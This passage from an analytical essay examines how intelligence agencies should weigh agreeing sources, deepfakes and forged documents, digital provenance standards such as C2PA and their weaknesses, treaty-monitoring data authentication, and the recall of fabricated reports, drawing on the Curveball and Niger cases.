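Bovens and Hartmann also assume that the witnesses are partially reliable. Such a witness reports a claim with probability p if it is true and with a lower probability q if it is false. Their measure of unreliability, x, is q divided by p, which is the likelihood ratio turned upside down. If p equals q, the witness might as well be flipping a coin, and any agreement is luck. If q is zero, the witness never reports a falsehood, and agreement is unnecessary. For n independent witnesses who are equally reliable and each report a different claim, the probability that all the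 claims are true is

a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₙxⁿ)

Here a₀ is the probability, before anyone reports, that all n claims are true, a₁ is the probability that exactly one is false, and so on up to aₙ, the probability that all are false. The three documents in the worked example make the same claim, so their claims are either all true or all false, and a₀ and a₃ are both 0.5. Since x is 0.25/0.625, or 0.4, the formula gives 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.064), which is the same 94 percent.

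Reports that are merely consistent support a story less than reports that make the same claim, because some of the consistent claims can be false while others are true. Suppose there is initially a 30 percent chance that all three claims are true. If the witnesses make the same claim, their reports raise this to 87 percent. Suppose instead that they make different claims that tend to be true or false together, with a 20 percent chance that exactly one is false, 20 percent that exactly two are, and 30 percent that all are. The same witnesses then raise the probability that all three are true only to 70 percent.

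Agreement between independent sources is the strongest evidence when what they agree on is unlikely. In an example from *From Unreliable Sources*, an analyst asks someone for a seven-digit code. He can't remember it, so the analyst asks him to blurt out a number. An independent source also blurts out that number. Two random guesses would match with a probability of one in ten million, so the analyst may have learned the code from two people who each thought they were guessing. In *Bayesian Epistemology*, Bovens and Hartmann call this "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning. Their chapter *Testimony* (2003) discusses how an implausible report from several independent witnesses can deserve more confidence than a plausible one.

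*Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence* (Poston, 2021) recounts proofs that under certain conditions agreement cannot raise the probability of a claim at all. Suppose two people give the same number for a code. If both guessed at random, the match was luck, but such a match is so improbable that random guessing is hard to believe. They may have half remembered the code, or both may have given a number they had seen elsewhere, such as a taxi company's. The match makes coincidence very unlikely, but the analyst still has to decide whether the sources agree because the claim is true or because they drew on a common origin.

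The idea of mobile weapons plants was more like the taxi number than the code. Putting a factory on a truck is an obvious way to evade inspectors, so several fabricators could have thought of it separately. As *Case Study* describes them, the other three reports supported little more than this general idea. One that independently matched Curveball's description of a particular building's interior would have been much better evidence.

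Honest witnesses can also agree on something false. Schum and Martin, in *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence*, studied how people in court trials judge evidence that reaches a conclusion only through a chain of steps. Secular Frontier's *How to Think about Historical Evidence about Anything, Part 1* sets out the chain that Schum used for a witness:

1. He says that something happened. If he is truthful, he believes it.
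2. He believes it. If he is objective, his belief follows what his senses told him and not what he expected or wanted.
3. His senses told him so. If they were accurate, it happened.

Two witnesses corroborate each other only if the information reached them by entirely separate routes. Suppose a forger slips a false order into a ministry's files, and two clerks who read it later describe it to different intelligence services. Both are truthful and objective, and both read the page correctly. Separate interviews would show that they had not conferred, yet their agreement would be no evidence that a minister gave the order. Honest people can end up corroborating a forged document, and checks on those people will find nothing wrong.

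Relaying a report can only make it less reliable. *From Unreliable Sources* gives the example of someone who receives information that is 50 percent reliable and passes it on with 90 percent reliability, which leaves it 45 percent reliable. Likewise, the two agencies that relayed Curveball's words to American analysts could not make them more accurate.

Analysts may also be tempted to count evidence twice when sources agree. An analyst might rate Curveball as more reliable because an asylum seeker supports him, then count the asylum seeker as additional support for the same claim. *Evaluating corroborative evidence* asks whether this reasoning is a fallacy. *From Unreliable Sources* holds that inferring reliability from agreement is always a fallacy, and that adversaries exploit it by creating several unreliable sources that appear to confirm one another. That seems too strict, because a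 source whose claims repeatedly match independent records has earned some trust. The mistake is to use the same match both to raise the source's rating and to support the claim.

### Fewer bits of information in every recording

Human sources can coordinate their stories or lie to get asylum, so a recording used to be a good way to settle a dispute between them. According to Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019), people trusted video and audio partly because faking them took a lot of time and money. The philosopher Don Fallis argued in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020) that deepfakes threaten knowledge by reducing the information that videos carry.

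Fallis again measures information by the likelihood ratio. He compares genuine videos to venomous coral snakes, whose bright bands warn predators away. Some harmless king snakes have similar bands, and the more of them there are, the less information the bands carry about venom, even though the coral snakes haven't changed. In the same way, fake videos weaken the evidence from genuine ones.

*Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* (2022) illustrates its argument with a video of a politician committing a crime. The video has a 90 percent chance of being true before deepfakes and a 50 percent chance afterwards. If the odds were even before anyone saw it, the likelihood ratio has fallen from 9:1 to 1:1, and the video no longer provides evidence.

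The same paper argues that Fallis exaggerates the danger, because signals in nature remain reliable despite mimicry. Four things keep most of them reliable. The sender and receiver may want the same outcome, the signal may be physically hard to fake, faking may burden the sender more than honesty, and others may punish cheats. The paper argues that all four also protect photographs and videos. For example, most people who take pictures want to show what was there, and newspapers punish photographers who doctor their work.

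This argument works well for holiday photographs but is weak for intelligence. An enemy who sends a forged recording does not share the receiver's interests, and his government is more likely to reward him than to punish him. The remaining deterrents are cost and physical difficulty. The paper's evidence from 2022 was that a convincing deepfake required a graphics processor, editing skill and a lot of footage. The Israeli defendant who had AI draw his imaginary soldier making an "okay" sign apparently needed none of these.

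Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse*, also finds the more catastrophic predictions unconvincing, because manipulated photographs have a long history and social norms help people decide which recordings to trust. This is only partly reassuring for intelligence agencies, since much of what they receive comes from people whose work involves breaking those norms.

The size of the effect depends on f, and philosophers disagree about what should determine it. *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos* argues that a single sophisticated deepfake could undermine true beliefs from online video, if we might easily have watched it instead. An agency cannot wait until it has ruled out that possibility, so it needs to estimate how likely a fake is. Harris (2022), in *Real Fakes*, considers basing this estimate on the fakes that exist, people's ability to make them,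 or the propensity of convincing fakes to appear. He favours propensity, which depends on motive as well as ability. Anyone can now fake a video of a politician saying something dull, but few people have a reason to, so such a video is still good evidence.

An agency should therefore vary f with the content of a document. A forger has a much stronger reason to invent a ministry's order for uranium than its order for office chairs, especially when a government is known to be looking for a uranium order. In late 2002, a document that could help justify or prevent a war needed a much higher f than routine paperwork from the same office.

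### When agreement should raise suspicion

Analysts are seldom certain whether several reports share an origin. The next table uses the worked example again, with f at 0.25. In each row the agency has as many channels as documents, and every channel delivers. The third column is based on an assumed 20 percent chance, before anything arrived, that one item would feed all the channels.

| Agreeing documents | Probability of a programme if they are independent | If there was a 20% chance of one origin | If they have one origin |
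|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 71% | 71% |
| 2 | 86% | 81% | 71% |
| 3 | 94% | 84% | 71% |
| 5 | 99% | 80% | 71% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 73% | 71% |

In the third column, confidence peaks at three documents and then falls. Even if the programme exists, each independent channel delivers something only 62.5 percent of the time, so ten deliveries out of ten are better explained by a single item feeding all ten channels. The probability of a common origin rises from 20 percent to 46 percent after three documents and to 96 percent after ten. An analyst should therefore worry when sources agree more completely than honest sources could be expected to.

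Honest witnesses to a meeting will usually agree on who was there but disagree about the seating or the exact words. If three of them recite the same sentence, they have probably rehearsed it or read it somewhere.

Shared mistakes are an even better warning, because independent witnesses are unlikely to make the same mistake. Suppose someone writing from his own knowledge would give an official the wrong title one time in 100, while someone copying a flawed document would nearly always repeat the error. If two reports contain the same wrong title, the likelihood ratio in favour of copying is about 100. The CIA could have looked for shared errors like this between the Niger papers and the "verbatim text" it had received months earlier.

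AI makes shared wording and errors a less dependable warning that sources have a common origin. A forger can have a language model rewrite one false story as a memo, a diary entry and a transcript, each in a different style, and remove the shared errors. AI could also give sources a common origin that nobody intended. Two fabricators who have never met might ask the same chatbot how a secret weapons plant would work and sell similar answers to two services. Investigators would find no contact between them. Agencies should therefore give less weight to agreement on anything a chatbot would readily suggest, which they can identify by asking several chatbots the same question.

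### Does cheap forgery defeat corroboration?

The case that it does can be put as an argument with four premises:

1. Agreement supports a claim only if it would be less likely were the claim false.
2. When a claim is false, detailed agreement usually comes from a common origin.
3. AI lets one forger produce many agreeing items cheaply.
4. Analysts cannot tell these items from items with separate origins.

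If all four are true, ten documents that agree give an agency little more evidence than one would.

The first premise is Bayes' rule, and the second is hard to dispute when the agreement is too detailed to be coincidence. The premise about AI is partly true today. Harris, in *Why deepfakes pose less of a threat than many predict*, accepts that AI could in principle mass-produce videos that agree with one another, so their consistency would be weak evidence. Forgers who try this still leave clues, such as reused faces and conflicting account numbers, but it would be unwise to rely on these clues because a forger can check for them first.

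The argument is weakest where it assumes that analysts cannot tell the origins apart. Harris proposes relying on trusted sources, as viewers can rely on a reputable broadcaster, but this works only if the source has checked the item. The Americans could not judge from the German service's reputation whether Curveball was lying.

Evidence from different physical channels is a better check on forgery. An agency gets its own satellite images, air or soil samples, and another country's customs records by separate routes. A forger who can write a perfect memo still has to put a building where the satellite will photograph it, release the right chemical near the sampler, and get a false entry into the customs records. AI has made forging a memo much cheaper, but it has done far less to reduce the cost of putting up a building.

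The worked example shows how much a separate channel adds. The first item is a document for which f is 0.25. The second is a satellite image, which is assumed to show a suitable plant with probability 0.5 if the programme exists. A decoy or a harmless building is assumed to produce the same image with probability 0.05, whether or not the programme exists. The image then has a likelihood ratio of 10.5. Together the two items have a ratio of about 26, which makes the probability of a programme 96 percent. That is slightly higher than three independent documents would give and far higher than any number of documents from one forger would give.

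Different kinds of evidence do not always come from different channels. An intercepted call, a leaked memo and a video on Telegram used to require different skills to fake, and different parts of an agency still collect them. One person with a laptop can now fake all three, and an adversary who knows where the agency collects may be able to plant them there. Analysts counting channels should therefore count the separate places a forger would have to get into, not the departments that reported.

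A falsehood from one source can also affect how people interpret evidence from another. The satellite photographs of Iraqi tanker trucks were genuine, but Curveball's lies could still affect how people read them, because confidence about biological weapons had raised confidence about chemical ones. An agency could reduce this risk by asking some imagery analysts to describe a site before they learn what a human source has said about it.

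Some claims concern things that leave no physical trace for another channel to detect. Satellite images can reveal a factory, but not whether a president has privately ordered his generals to use chemical weapons if the capital is threatened. Only people, documents and recordings could corroborate such an order. Easy forgery is therefore most damaging to intelligence about intentions, where an agency has to rely on knowing who each source is and how each item reached it.

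## Provenance requirements for incoming evidence

Provenance is the record of where an item came from and who has held or changed it since. An examiner authenticates a photograph by looking for signs of forgery in the photograph itself, while an officer checking its provenance asks who took it, with what camera, and how it reached the agency. A good forgery can pass the examination even though its supposed history is false, and a genuine photograph can arrive with no history because the person who took it feared being identified.

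Police and courts record provenance in a chain of custody, in which everyone who handles an item signs for it and notes when they received it and what they did with it. A single gap is enough for someone to swap the item. An Italian journalist gave the Niger papers to the US embassy in Rome, but that is only one link. A full chain would also name every earlier holder, back to the office in Niger where the papers were written. No office there had written them, so the chain could not have been completed.

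### How a signed file works

Software can attach a record of this kind to a digital file. The main standard is Content Credentials, which comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies that includes Adobe, Microsoft, Google and the BBC. For a photograph, the process that C2PA describes works roughly as follows:

1. The camera takes the picture and writes statements about it, such as the time, the place and the device. The standard calls these assertions.
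2. The camera computes a hash of the picture, which is a short string of characters calculated from the whole file. The same file always gives the same hash. Changing one pixel gives a different hash, and nobody has a practical way to make a second file that matches the first.
3. The camera puts the hash and the assertions into a block of data called a manifest and signs it with a private key, a secret number stored in the camera. Anyone can use the matching public key to confirm the signature, but nobody can use it to make one.
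4. A certificate connects the key to its owner. In it, an organisation called a certificate authority vouches that the key belongs to, say, a Nikon camera. Secure websites rely on the same technology, as C2PA (2025) notes.
5. If someone edits the picture with a program that supports the standard, the program records the change in a new manifest and signs that with its own key.
6. The recipient's software computes the hash again, compares it with the one in the manifest, confirms the signature and looks for the signer on a list of trusted ones.

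The edit history can have gaps. If someone crops the picture in an ordinary program, nothing records the crop, and whoever signs the file next implicitly vouches for the crop. A picture made from several others lists them as "ingredients" but usually doesn't contain the original files, so the recipient can't recheck them and has to trust the checks made by the program that combined them.

A valid signature proves that someone with a particular key signed a file and its assertions, and that nobody has since changed the parts the signature protects. It doesn't prove that the assertions are true. *Content Credentials*, C2PA's technical specification, bases trust on the signer's identity. If the German service had digitally signed Curveball's reports, every signature would have been valid because the reports did come from the service, but his claims about mobile weapons plants would still have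 been false.

### Government guidance and rules

In January 2025 the US National Security Agency (NSA) and its cybersecurity partners in Australia, Canada and Britain published *Content Credentials*, which gives guidance on the standard. It tells organisations to start by keeping metadata, the descriptive data attached to a file, unaltered while they receive, store and distribute it. It warns that this may be a significant challenge for some, and also recommends storing original files where nobody can overwrite them. Organisations whose networks are cut off from the internet, as many secret networks are, may need to obtain the certificates of important publishers in advance.

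The guidance suggests that police cameras could sign evidence at the sensor, and that satellite image providers should consider signing their images too, perhaps after updating the software on satellites already in orbit. It says credentials can help establish who made an item and when, where and how, but not why.

The NSA guidance says that an unsigned file's missing provenance "should not automatically" make it less trustworthy, because people may withhold provenance for privacy or lack the equipment to record it. It also predicts that widespread signing could make the public suspicious of everything unsigned. That suspicion would be partly justified, since a missing signature is more informative when genuine files nearly always have one.

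Governments have since adopted provenance mostly for material that they or companies publish. California and the European Union began requiring embedded data in AI-generated images and audio in August 2026, according to Maxwell's *California, European Union Enact Laws Requiring Embedded Data on AI-Generated Images* (2026). That October, Government Communications' *Content Credentials* announced that the British government is trying out signatures on some of its own content. A bill in the US Congress called for a Defense Department plan by June 2026 covering media the department releases to the public.

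These measures are less useful to an agency that receives evidence from people who may want to deceive it. Labels can expose careless forgeries, as Google's watermark did with the *Tehran Times* picture, but a forger can avoid them by using an open-source model that doesn't add any.

### A camera that signed a flying pug

In September 2025 a photographer named Adam Horshack found a way to make a Nikon Z6 III sign a picture it had not taken. He had two of these cameras and had enabled signing on only one. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025), he used the other to photograph a graphic that read "Hacked by Horshack!" and moved its memory card to the signing camera. He then used that camera's multiple-exposure mode, which can lay a new exposure over a stored picture, and the camera signed the result as a picture it had taken.

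This first fake was only a photograph of a screenshot. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates* reports that Horshack then wrote software that converts any image into Nikon's raw format. He used it to obtain a valid signature on an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes the signed picture as an exact digital copy, so it had none of the visual traces of a photographed screen.

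Nikon suspended its signing service, but this only stopped cameras from getting new certificates. It then announced that it would revoke all the certificates it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. Revocation works only if the recipient's software checks for it, and heise online's *Photo news* reported that other verification sites still accepted the faked images.

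*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of one of the faked pictures months after Nikon had revoked the certificate. Adobe's checking tool reported the signature as valid, another tool reported it as invalid, and neither showed the revocation. The standard makes revocation checks optional to protect users' privacy. The 2002 estimate contained a similar mistake, since it counted a source whom the Defense Intelligence Agency had already declared a fabricator.

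Golaszewski and colleagues, one of whom works at the NSA, also found ways to falsify the date and place of a signed picture. Nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp, so they could replace it without invalidating the signature. Google's Pixel 10 Pro leaves the location outside the protected part of the file, which the standard allows so that people can remove it for privacy. The researchers entered a false location, and a checking tool displayed it without a warning. This should worry an agency, because someone can pass off an old photograph of a weapons plant as recent by falsifying only the date.

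Signatures can also expire. A picture from a trial run by Arizona's secretary of state passed the check in January 2025 but failed it a year later, although nobody had changed the file. An agency that may have to defend a judgment years later should therefore check each item on the day it arrives and save the result. The researchers advise against relying on the standard for legal evidence yet. Version 2.3 of the specification adopted some of their suggestions in January 2026, but version 2.4, in April, addressed none of the others.

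### Problems that better software won't fix

Much evidence would arrive unsigned even if every camera signed its pictures. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads strip the credentials from a file. Goedecke, a blogger, found that sending an image as a Facebook message removed them. The flag videos from Ukraine reached analysts through social media, so a signature on the original footage would probably not have survived.

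C2PA's remedy for a lost manifest is to hide a watermark in the picture that leads to a stored copy. The file then has two records of its origin, which can conflict. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) points out that one file can have a valid credential that attributes it to a human and a watermark that marks it as AI-made. A forger can also replace the manifest with a new one that makes different assertions. The new signature may be valid, so an examiner also has to check who signed the file.

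Whoever owns the signing device can interfere with it. *Signing Right Away* (2025) explains that signing software on an untrusted device can authenticate only the pixels it receives and can't verify that they came from the camera's sensor. In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) conclude that an ordinary offline camera can't provide high-confidence provenance. They recommend a secure enclave, a protected part of the hardware that shields the signing process from other programs and ideally from the owner. Even so, they expect sophisticated actors, including states, to be able to remove or undermine every current method. This admission is more credible than it would be from a rival, because they work at Microsoft, which helped to found C2PA and has an interest in the standard's success.

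A camera with secure hardware will still sign a photograph of a screen. Horshack could have obtained a signed picture of his graphic, without exploiting any flaw, by pointing the camera at his monitor. The signature would have been correct, since the camera did photograph what was in front of it. A signed photograph of a secret order therefore shows only that a camera recorded something that looked like one.

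Young and colleagues also warn of "reversal" attacks, which make genuine items look synthetic. For example, an opponent could take a genuine photograph of a massacre, use AI to retouch a patch of sky and circulate the new version. Its credential would correctly show that AI had altered the picture, and many viewers would dismiss the whole scene as fake. Young and colleagues suggest that verification tools show where each edit occurred, so that an analyst could see that the image of the bodies had not been altered.

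Provenance can expose a source. Masnick (2026), in *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, retells a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS. A documentary maker wants to leak footage anonymously, but her editing software supports C2PA and asked for her name, email address and country when she installed it. The file could then identify her. An official who photographs papers in a hostile country's ministry could face prison or execution if identified this way, so an agency that insists on signed originals may be asking its agents to incriminate themselves.

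### Seismometers on a rival's soil

Treaty monitors had to solve a harder problem than camera makers, because the country being monitored would have physical control of the sensor. In the early 1970s Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, was working on seismic stations that would sit in boreholes in the Soviet Union and detect underground explosions that violated a proposed ban on nuclear tests. Gustavus Simmons, who worked on the problem there, calls the country where the sensor is located the host and the country that receives the data the monitor.

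The host could have altered the data on their way out. Encrypting the data would have prevented this, but the Soviets could not have accepted messages they couldn't read, because the station might have been sending other secrets. Simmons explains in *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes* that the Americans needed data that the host could read but not forge.

In 1972 he and two colleagues found a compromise. The station would send its readings openly and add a short code, calculated from the whole message with a secret key. The Soviets would receive the key soon afterwards and could confirm that the code hid nothing. By then the station would be using a new key, so the Soviets could not forge current data with the old one.

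Public-key cryptography later removed the delay. The station encrypts its readings with a key that only the Americans know, and the Soviets get a second key that can decrypt messages but not create them. Each message also includes details that the Americans expect, such as the station's number, the date and a running message number, so the Soviets can't send last week's quiet recording on the day of a test.

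The expected details also determine how hard a message is to forge. In an example from *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985), a 64-bit message consists of 48 bits of data followed by 16 zeros. A forger without the key has to guess a 64-bit string that decrypts to a message ending in 16 zeros. Of the 2⁶⁴ possible strings, 2⁴⁸ do, so a guess succeeds with probability one in 65,536. Each additional expected bit halves that probability.

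All of this fails if the host can extract the key, so the equipment also needs physical protection. In Simmons's design, the borehole package erases its key if anyone tampers with it. Sandia National Laboratories' *Verification of Arms Control Treaties* (1989) describes tamper-proof enclosures for a station meant to run unattended. *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* (1996), also from Sandia, recommends public-key authentication at every critical station of the planned international network.

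Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) describes the network's safeguards. The equipment sits in a locked vault, cabinet or building with an intrusion switch, and the seismic data stream includes the switch's state. A security token generates the signing keys, and lists record when each certificate is valid. If a signature fails verification, the data centre doesn't use the data to detect events. Other seismic networks can be much less secure. According to GCN (2021), Greek researchers found that they could interrupt and falsify data from networked sensors of the kind that independent monitors use.

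A signature protects the data only after the sensor has recorded them. In *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, Simmons assumes that the host can cheat only by manipulating the data. A host could instead leave the electronics alone and disturb the ground around the sensor, and the station would sign an accurate record of misleading vibrations. The international network's analysts partly guard against this by watching for sudden changes in a station's background noise and comparing its signals with those of other stations, since a host can't easily disturb the ground in several other countries at the same time.

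Simmons also considered how the monitor could convince anyone else. If the Americans had the only signing key, they could forge evidence of a Soviet test, and the Soviets could dismiss genuine evidence as an American forgery. He proposed that the United States, the Soviet Union and at least one third party each install a signing device with its own secret key, and that every message pass through all of them. A forgery would then require all the parties to cooperate. An agency that wants to persuade other governments has the same problem, since it could have fabricated whatever it shows them.

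The monitor can also cheat more subtly, by hiding information in the station's messages. Simmons showed that a dishonest designer could give the station two secret keys whose messages both decrypt correctly with the host's key. The host would read every message and find nothing wrong, while the choice of key sent the monitor one hidden bit each time. A rival therefore has reason to be wary of foreign signing equipment, even when it can read everything the equipment sends.

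### Which sources can supply a record

Sandia was able to design provenance into the station before it recorded anything. Intelligence agencies can do this for only some of their inputs. The grouping below is an inference from the cases discussed so far.

| Input | Can the agency demand provenance? | What to ask for | What the record leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own sensors | Yes | Signature at the sensor, tamper alarms, a log of transfers | Whether someone put a decoy in front of the sensor |
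| Commercial imagery | Yes, by contract | Signed original, direct from the company | Whether the company is honest and secure |
| Liaison reports | Partly, since the partner can refuse | Signed transmission; how the source knows; who relayed the report | Whether the source is telling the truth |
| Stolen papers | Only from the theft onwards | Who took them, when, and from which room or computer | Whether the owner planted them |
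| Leaks | Rarely | The original file, if the leaker can send it safely | Who the leaker is and what he left out |
| Social media | Rarely | The uploader's original file and the earliest posting | Almost everything before the first posting |

A contract for commercial imagery would protect the customer from some existing forgeries. The doctored refinery picture posted under MizarVision's name could fool people who found it online, but not a customer who downloads images directly from the company.

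Liaison services protect their sources, so they will not hand over a full provenance record, but they can answer narrower questions without naming anyone. When a foreign service gave the CIA the "verbatim text" of the uranium agreement, the agency could have asked whether the service had the document itself and whether its three reports came from the same set of papers. Honest answers could have shown the CIA that it had one origin to investigate instead of three.

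A flawless record of how stolen papers were handled can begin too late to show that they were forged. For example, an agent can correctly log every step after he takes an order from a ministry's safe, even if his own government put a false order there for him to find.

An agency can start its own record of any item on the day it arrives, without help from the source. It can compute a hash, store the original securely, and write down who delivered the item and what they said about it. Citation rules then have to keep this record attached to every assessment that uses the item. The CIA lacked an intake record for the Niger papers. According to the Senate committee, none of the CIA representatives at the October 2002 meeting where the State Department offered copies could recall taking any, yet copies later turned up in a CIA vault.

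### A strict rule and a lenient one

An agency could refuse anything without provenance, or it could accept such items but give them less weight. The two rules would treat some genuine documents differently. Suppose an official in a weapons ministry uses his phone to photograph a genuine order to move chemical shells to a particular depot. He deletes the metadata in case border guards search the phone, leaves the country and offers the picture to a foreign service. The picture has no signature or log, and only his word connects it to the ministry.

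Under the strict rule, "no provenance, no use", the agency rejects the document, and its estimate of the probability of a secret programme stays at 50 percent. Under the lenient rule, "no provenance, lower weight", the agency can weigh the document as in the worked example on corroboration. With a forgery probability of 0.25, the document has a likelihood ratio of 2.5, which raises the estimate to 71 percent.

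The strict rule also deprives the agency of a lead. The order names a depot, which the agency might never photograph if it refused to read the order. If the agency reads the order and takes a satellite image that shows what the order describes, and the image has a likelihood ratio of 10.5, as in the earlier example, the probability rises to 96 percent.

There is still a good case for a strict rule. It is easy to apply, and an official who badly wants a document to be true can't argue his way around it. It would have excluded the Niger papers on the day they reached Rome. But it would probably not have excluded Curveball's statements, which reached Washington by a clear route from a known man through the German service.

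A rule that accepts only documents with a full provenance record can favour the most dangerous forgers. A government that wants to plant a false order can write it on the ministry's own computer and sign it with the ministry's real key. Suppose 40 documents arrive, half of them true. Only two of the true ones have a full record, because most sources don't dare to keep one, but a hostile service has supplied full records for four of the false ones. The rule accepts six documents, and only two of them are true, a lower share than in the original 40. These numbers are invented and show only that the rule can backfire.

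The lenient rule lets people reduce an item's weight without specifying by how much. For example, a paper called the uranium reports "fragmentary" without specifying how far the chairman of the Joint Chiefs should discount them. Weak items also accumulate, and a reader who sees ten may forget that they could all have the same origin.

An agency can decide how strict to be about a missing record by using the likelihood ratio, which is the share of forgeries that lack the record divided by the share of genuine items that lack it. Suppose an agency's own drones fail to sign genuine footage one time in 100, while 90 of every 100 forgeries slipped into its system lack a valid signature. A forged clip is then 90 times as likely as a genuine one to lack a valid signature, and the agency should refuse unsigned footage until someone explains the fault. For papers from defectors, suppose instead that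 90 of every 100 forgeries and 95 of every 100 genuine papers have no record. The ratio is 90 to 95, or nearly one, so a missing record is almost no help in judging whether a defector's papers are genuine.

"Lower weight" is therefore slightly wrong for evidence from defectors. The worked example's figure of 2.5 already allows for forgeries being common and the agency being unable to recognise them. An analyst who uses that figure and then gives the order less weight because it has no record counts the same doubt twice.

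A sensible policy would therefore be strict with the agency's own sensors and commercial suppliers, as the test-ban data centre is with failed signatures, and lenient with people who take risks to bring out papers. Analysts could immediately use a document with no provenance record as a lead, but they should not base a high-confidence judgment on such documents, however many they have, until evidence from a separate channel agrees.

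Forgers would learn about the exception and pose as frightened officials with photographs on their phones. If that raised the probability of a forged order from 0.25 to 0.5, the likelihood ratio would fall to 1.5, and the document would raise the probability of a programme only to 60 percent. The document could still justify a satellite pass, but an adversary who realised this could use forged orders to waste the agency's satellite time.

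The agency can also reconstruct some of the missing provenance by questioning the defector. He can say which room he took the picture in and on what day, how the order reached his desk, and who else had a copy. The agency can check his dates against border records, and another official who left the same ministry may remember the order.

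## Tracing and recalling reports found to be false

When an officer finds a border record that proves a defector lied, the defector's reports are already in other people's files. Analysts have quoted them, and policymakers have formed opinions from them. The agency can issue a fabrication notice, which warns that the source invents information, and it can recall the reports he supplied, which withdraws them. In May 2002 a US agency issued a fabrication notice about an Iraqi source but didn't recall his report, and the report became part of the case for war.

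### A known fabricator in the estimate

Representatives of the Iraqi National Congress in Washington brought the source to the Defense Intelligence Agency's attention. The agency's Defense HUMINT Service first questioned him around February 2002. He supplied one report, which said that Iraq had decided in 1996 to set up mobile germ-weapons laboratories to evade inspectors.

Source validation worked in his case. According to *Case Study*, a foreign service and the CIA's operations directorate soon judged him a fabricator and recommended a notice saying so. Defense HUMINT issued it in May, and senior policymakers learned that he was unreliable. But in July analysts began using his report in assessments again. It went into the October estimate and, about nine months after the notice, into Powell's speech to the Security Council.

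Defense HUMINT had never withdrawn the report, and the computer system did not attach the notice to it. An analyst who found the report in a search therefore saw no warning. To avoid using it, she had to remember a notice from months earlier and realise that the report came from the source the notice was about. Reports usually conceal their sources, so the text might not help her.

Officials had another chance to catch the mistake when they reviewed Powell's speech. A Defense HUMINT division chief who knew about the notice attended the meetings on 2 and 3 February 2003 where they went through the draft. He did not object, and later said he had not known that the information came from this source. The commission blamed his service for not checking beforehand what Powell was considering using.

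A recall would probably not have changed the estimate's conclusion. The CIA found after the war that this man and another source linked to the Iraqi National Congress had a "negligible" effect on the overall assessments. But a recall would have reduced the number of sources who seemed to corroborate Curveball from three to two. One of the remaining two was the asylum seeker. He later took back his story, but when the commission reported in 2005, nobody had recalled or corrected his report either.

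### Reluctance to recall

Agencies can also be slow to recall reports they know to be doubtful. The CIA took more than six months to recall Curveball's reports after the analysts who had investigated him in Iraq judged them false. *Case Study* quotes the CIA's inspector general on the reasons for the delay. Senior managers wanted the Iraq Survey Group to finish its work, the agency was still trying to interview Curveball, and the analysts' managers were struggling to settle a dispute among the analysts. Analysts added that their superiors worried about how a retreat would look to the agency's leaders and to officials "downtown".

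Some of this caution was reasonable. The managers did not want to disown Curveball and then discover that his story was true. But an agency can flag a report as doubtful without withdrawing it. The agency could have marked all of his reports "under review" in October 2003, which would have done little harm if he had turned out to be honest.

### The missing link from reports to papers

By 2005 Defense HUMINT had begun reissuing a fabricator's reports with the notice or recall attached electronically. The CIA's director was working on procedures for all the agencies' systems to link each original report to any notice, recall or correction. These changes would have warned the analyst who found the report in July 2002.

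The commission noted that the agencies still had no electronic way to track which sources a finished paper or briefing relied on. After a report was recalled, nobody could look up the papers that had used it, so it was difficult to correct them or warn their readers.

Recalling a false report requires finding every paper that used it. If all the papers have footnotes with standard serial numbers, a computer can find those that cite the report in seconds. Without such footnotes, someone has to reread the papers and guess which ones used it.

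Someone also has to reassess each judgment without the report. In the worked example on corroboration, three independent documents raised the probability of a secret weapons programme to 94 percent. If one proves to be forged and an analyst simply deletes it, the remaining two give 86 percent. That is too high, because the third channel has now delivered nothing genuine, and in that example a silent channel halves the odds, which lowers the probability to 76 percent. The agency should also revisit the rating of any source who agreed with the forged document, because the forgery may have improved it.

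### Paper mills and the source register

In 1953, US officials proposed a way to trace a fabricator's reports. In the early Cold War, American agencies had few ways of getting information from behind the Iron Curtain, and exile groups offered to sell it to them. Some of these groups were "paper mills", which sold invented intelligence. *Early Cold War intelligence paper mills* (2024) describes one, the Association of Hungarian Veterans. A mill could sell the same story to several agencies, which might then take each other's reports as confirmation.

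The heads of the US agencies discussed the problem in the Intelligence Advisory Committee. Its declassified file, *Interagency Source Registry* (1957), contains several plans for a shared register of sources. Under the version the committee approved in July 1952, each agency would send the CIA a description of every foreign source it used. The form covered aliases, scars, motives, pay, fingerprints and handwriting samples. The FBI did not have to identify its sources.

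A working group then drafted detailed rules, which the agencies did not approve. Only four CIA employees would have access to the room where the register was kept. An agency that dropped a fabricator would write a "drop memorandum" for circulation through the register. The memorandum should come with a list of every report based on the fabricator's information, including serial numbers, dates, subjects and the countries concerned. With such a list, analysts in 2002 could have found the Iraqi National Congress source's report without relying on memory.

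The CIA tried again in 1957 with a plan that required much less. An agency would keep a source's name to itself and send the register a card with his date of birth, place of birth, country of operation, status and a code number. If two cards had the same date and place of birth, the register would notify both agencies, and they would work out whether they were dealing with the same man. If the earlier card was marked "Paper Mill and Fabricator", the register would pass on what was known about him. The agency could still use him if it sent in a new card. If he seemed likely to keep selling fabricated information, the register would circulate a report "burning" him, which meant denouncing him to US agencies and, where necessary, to friendly foreign services.

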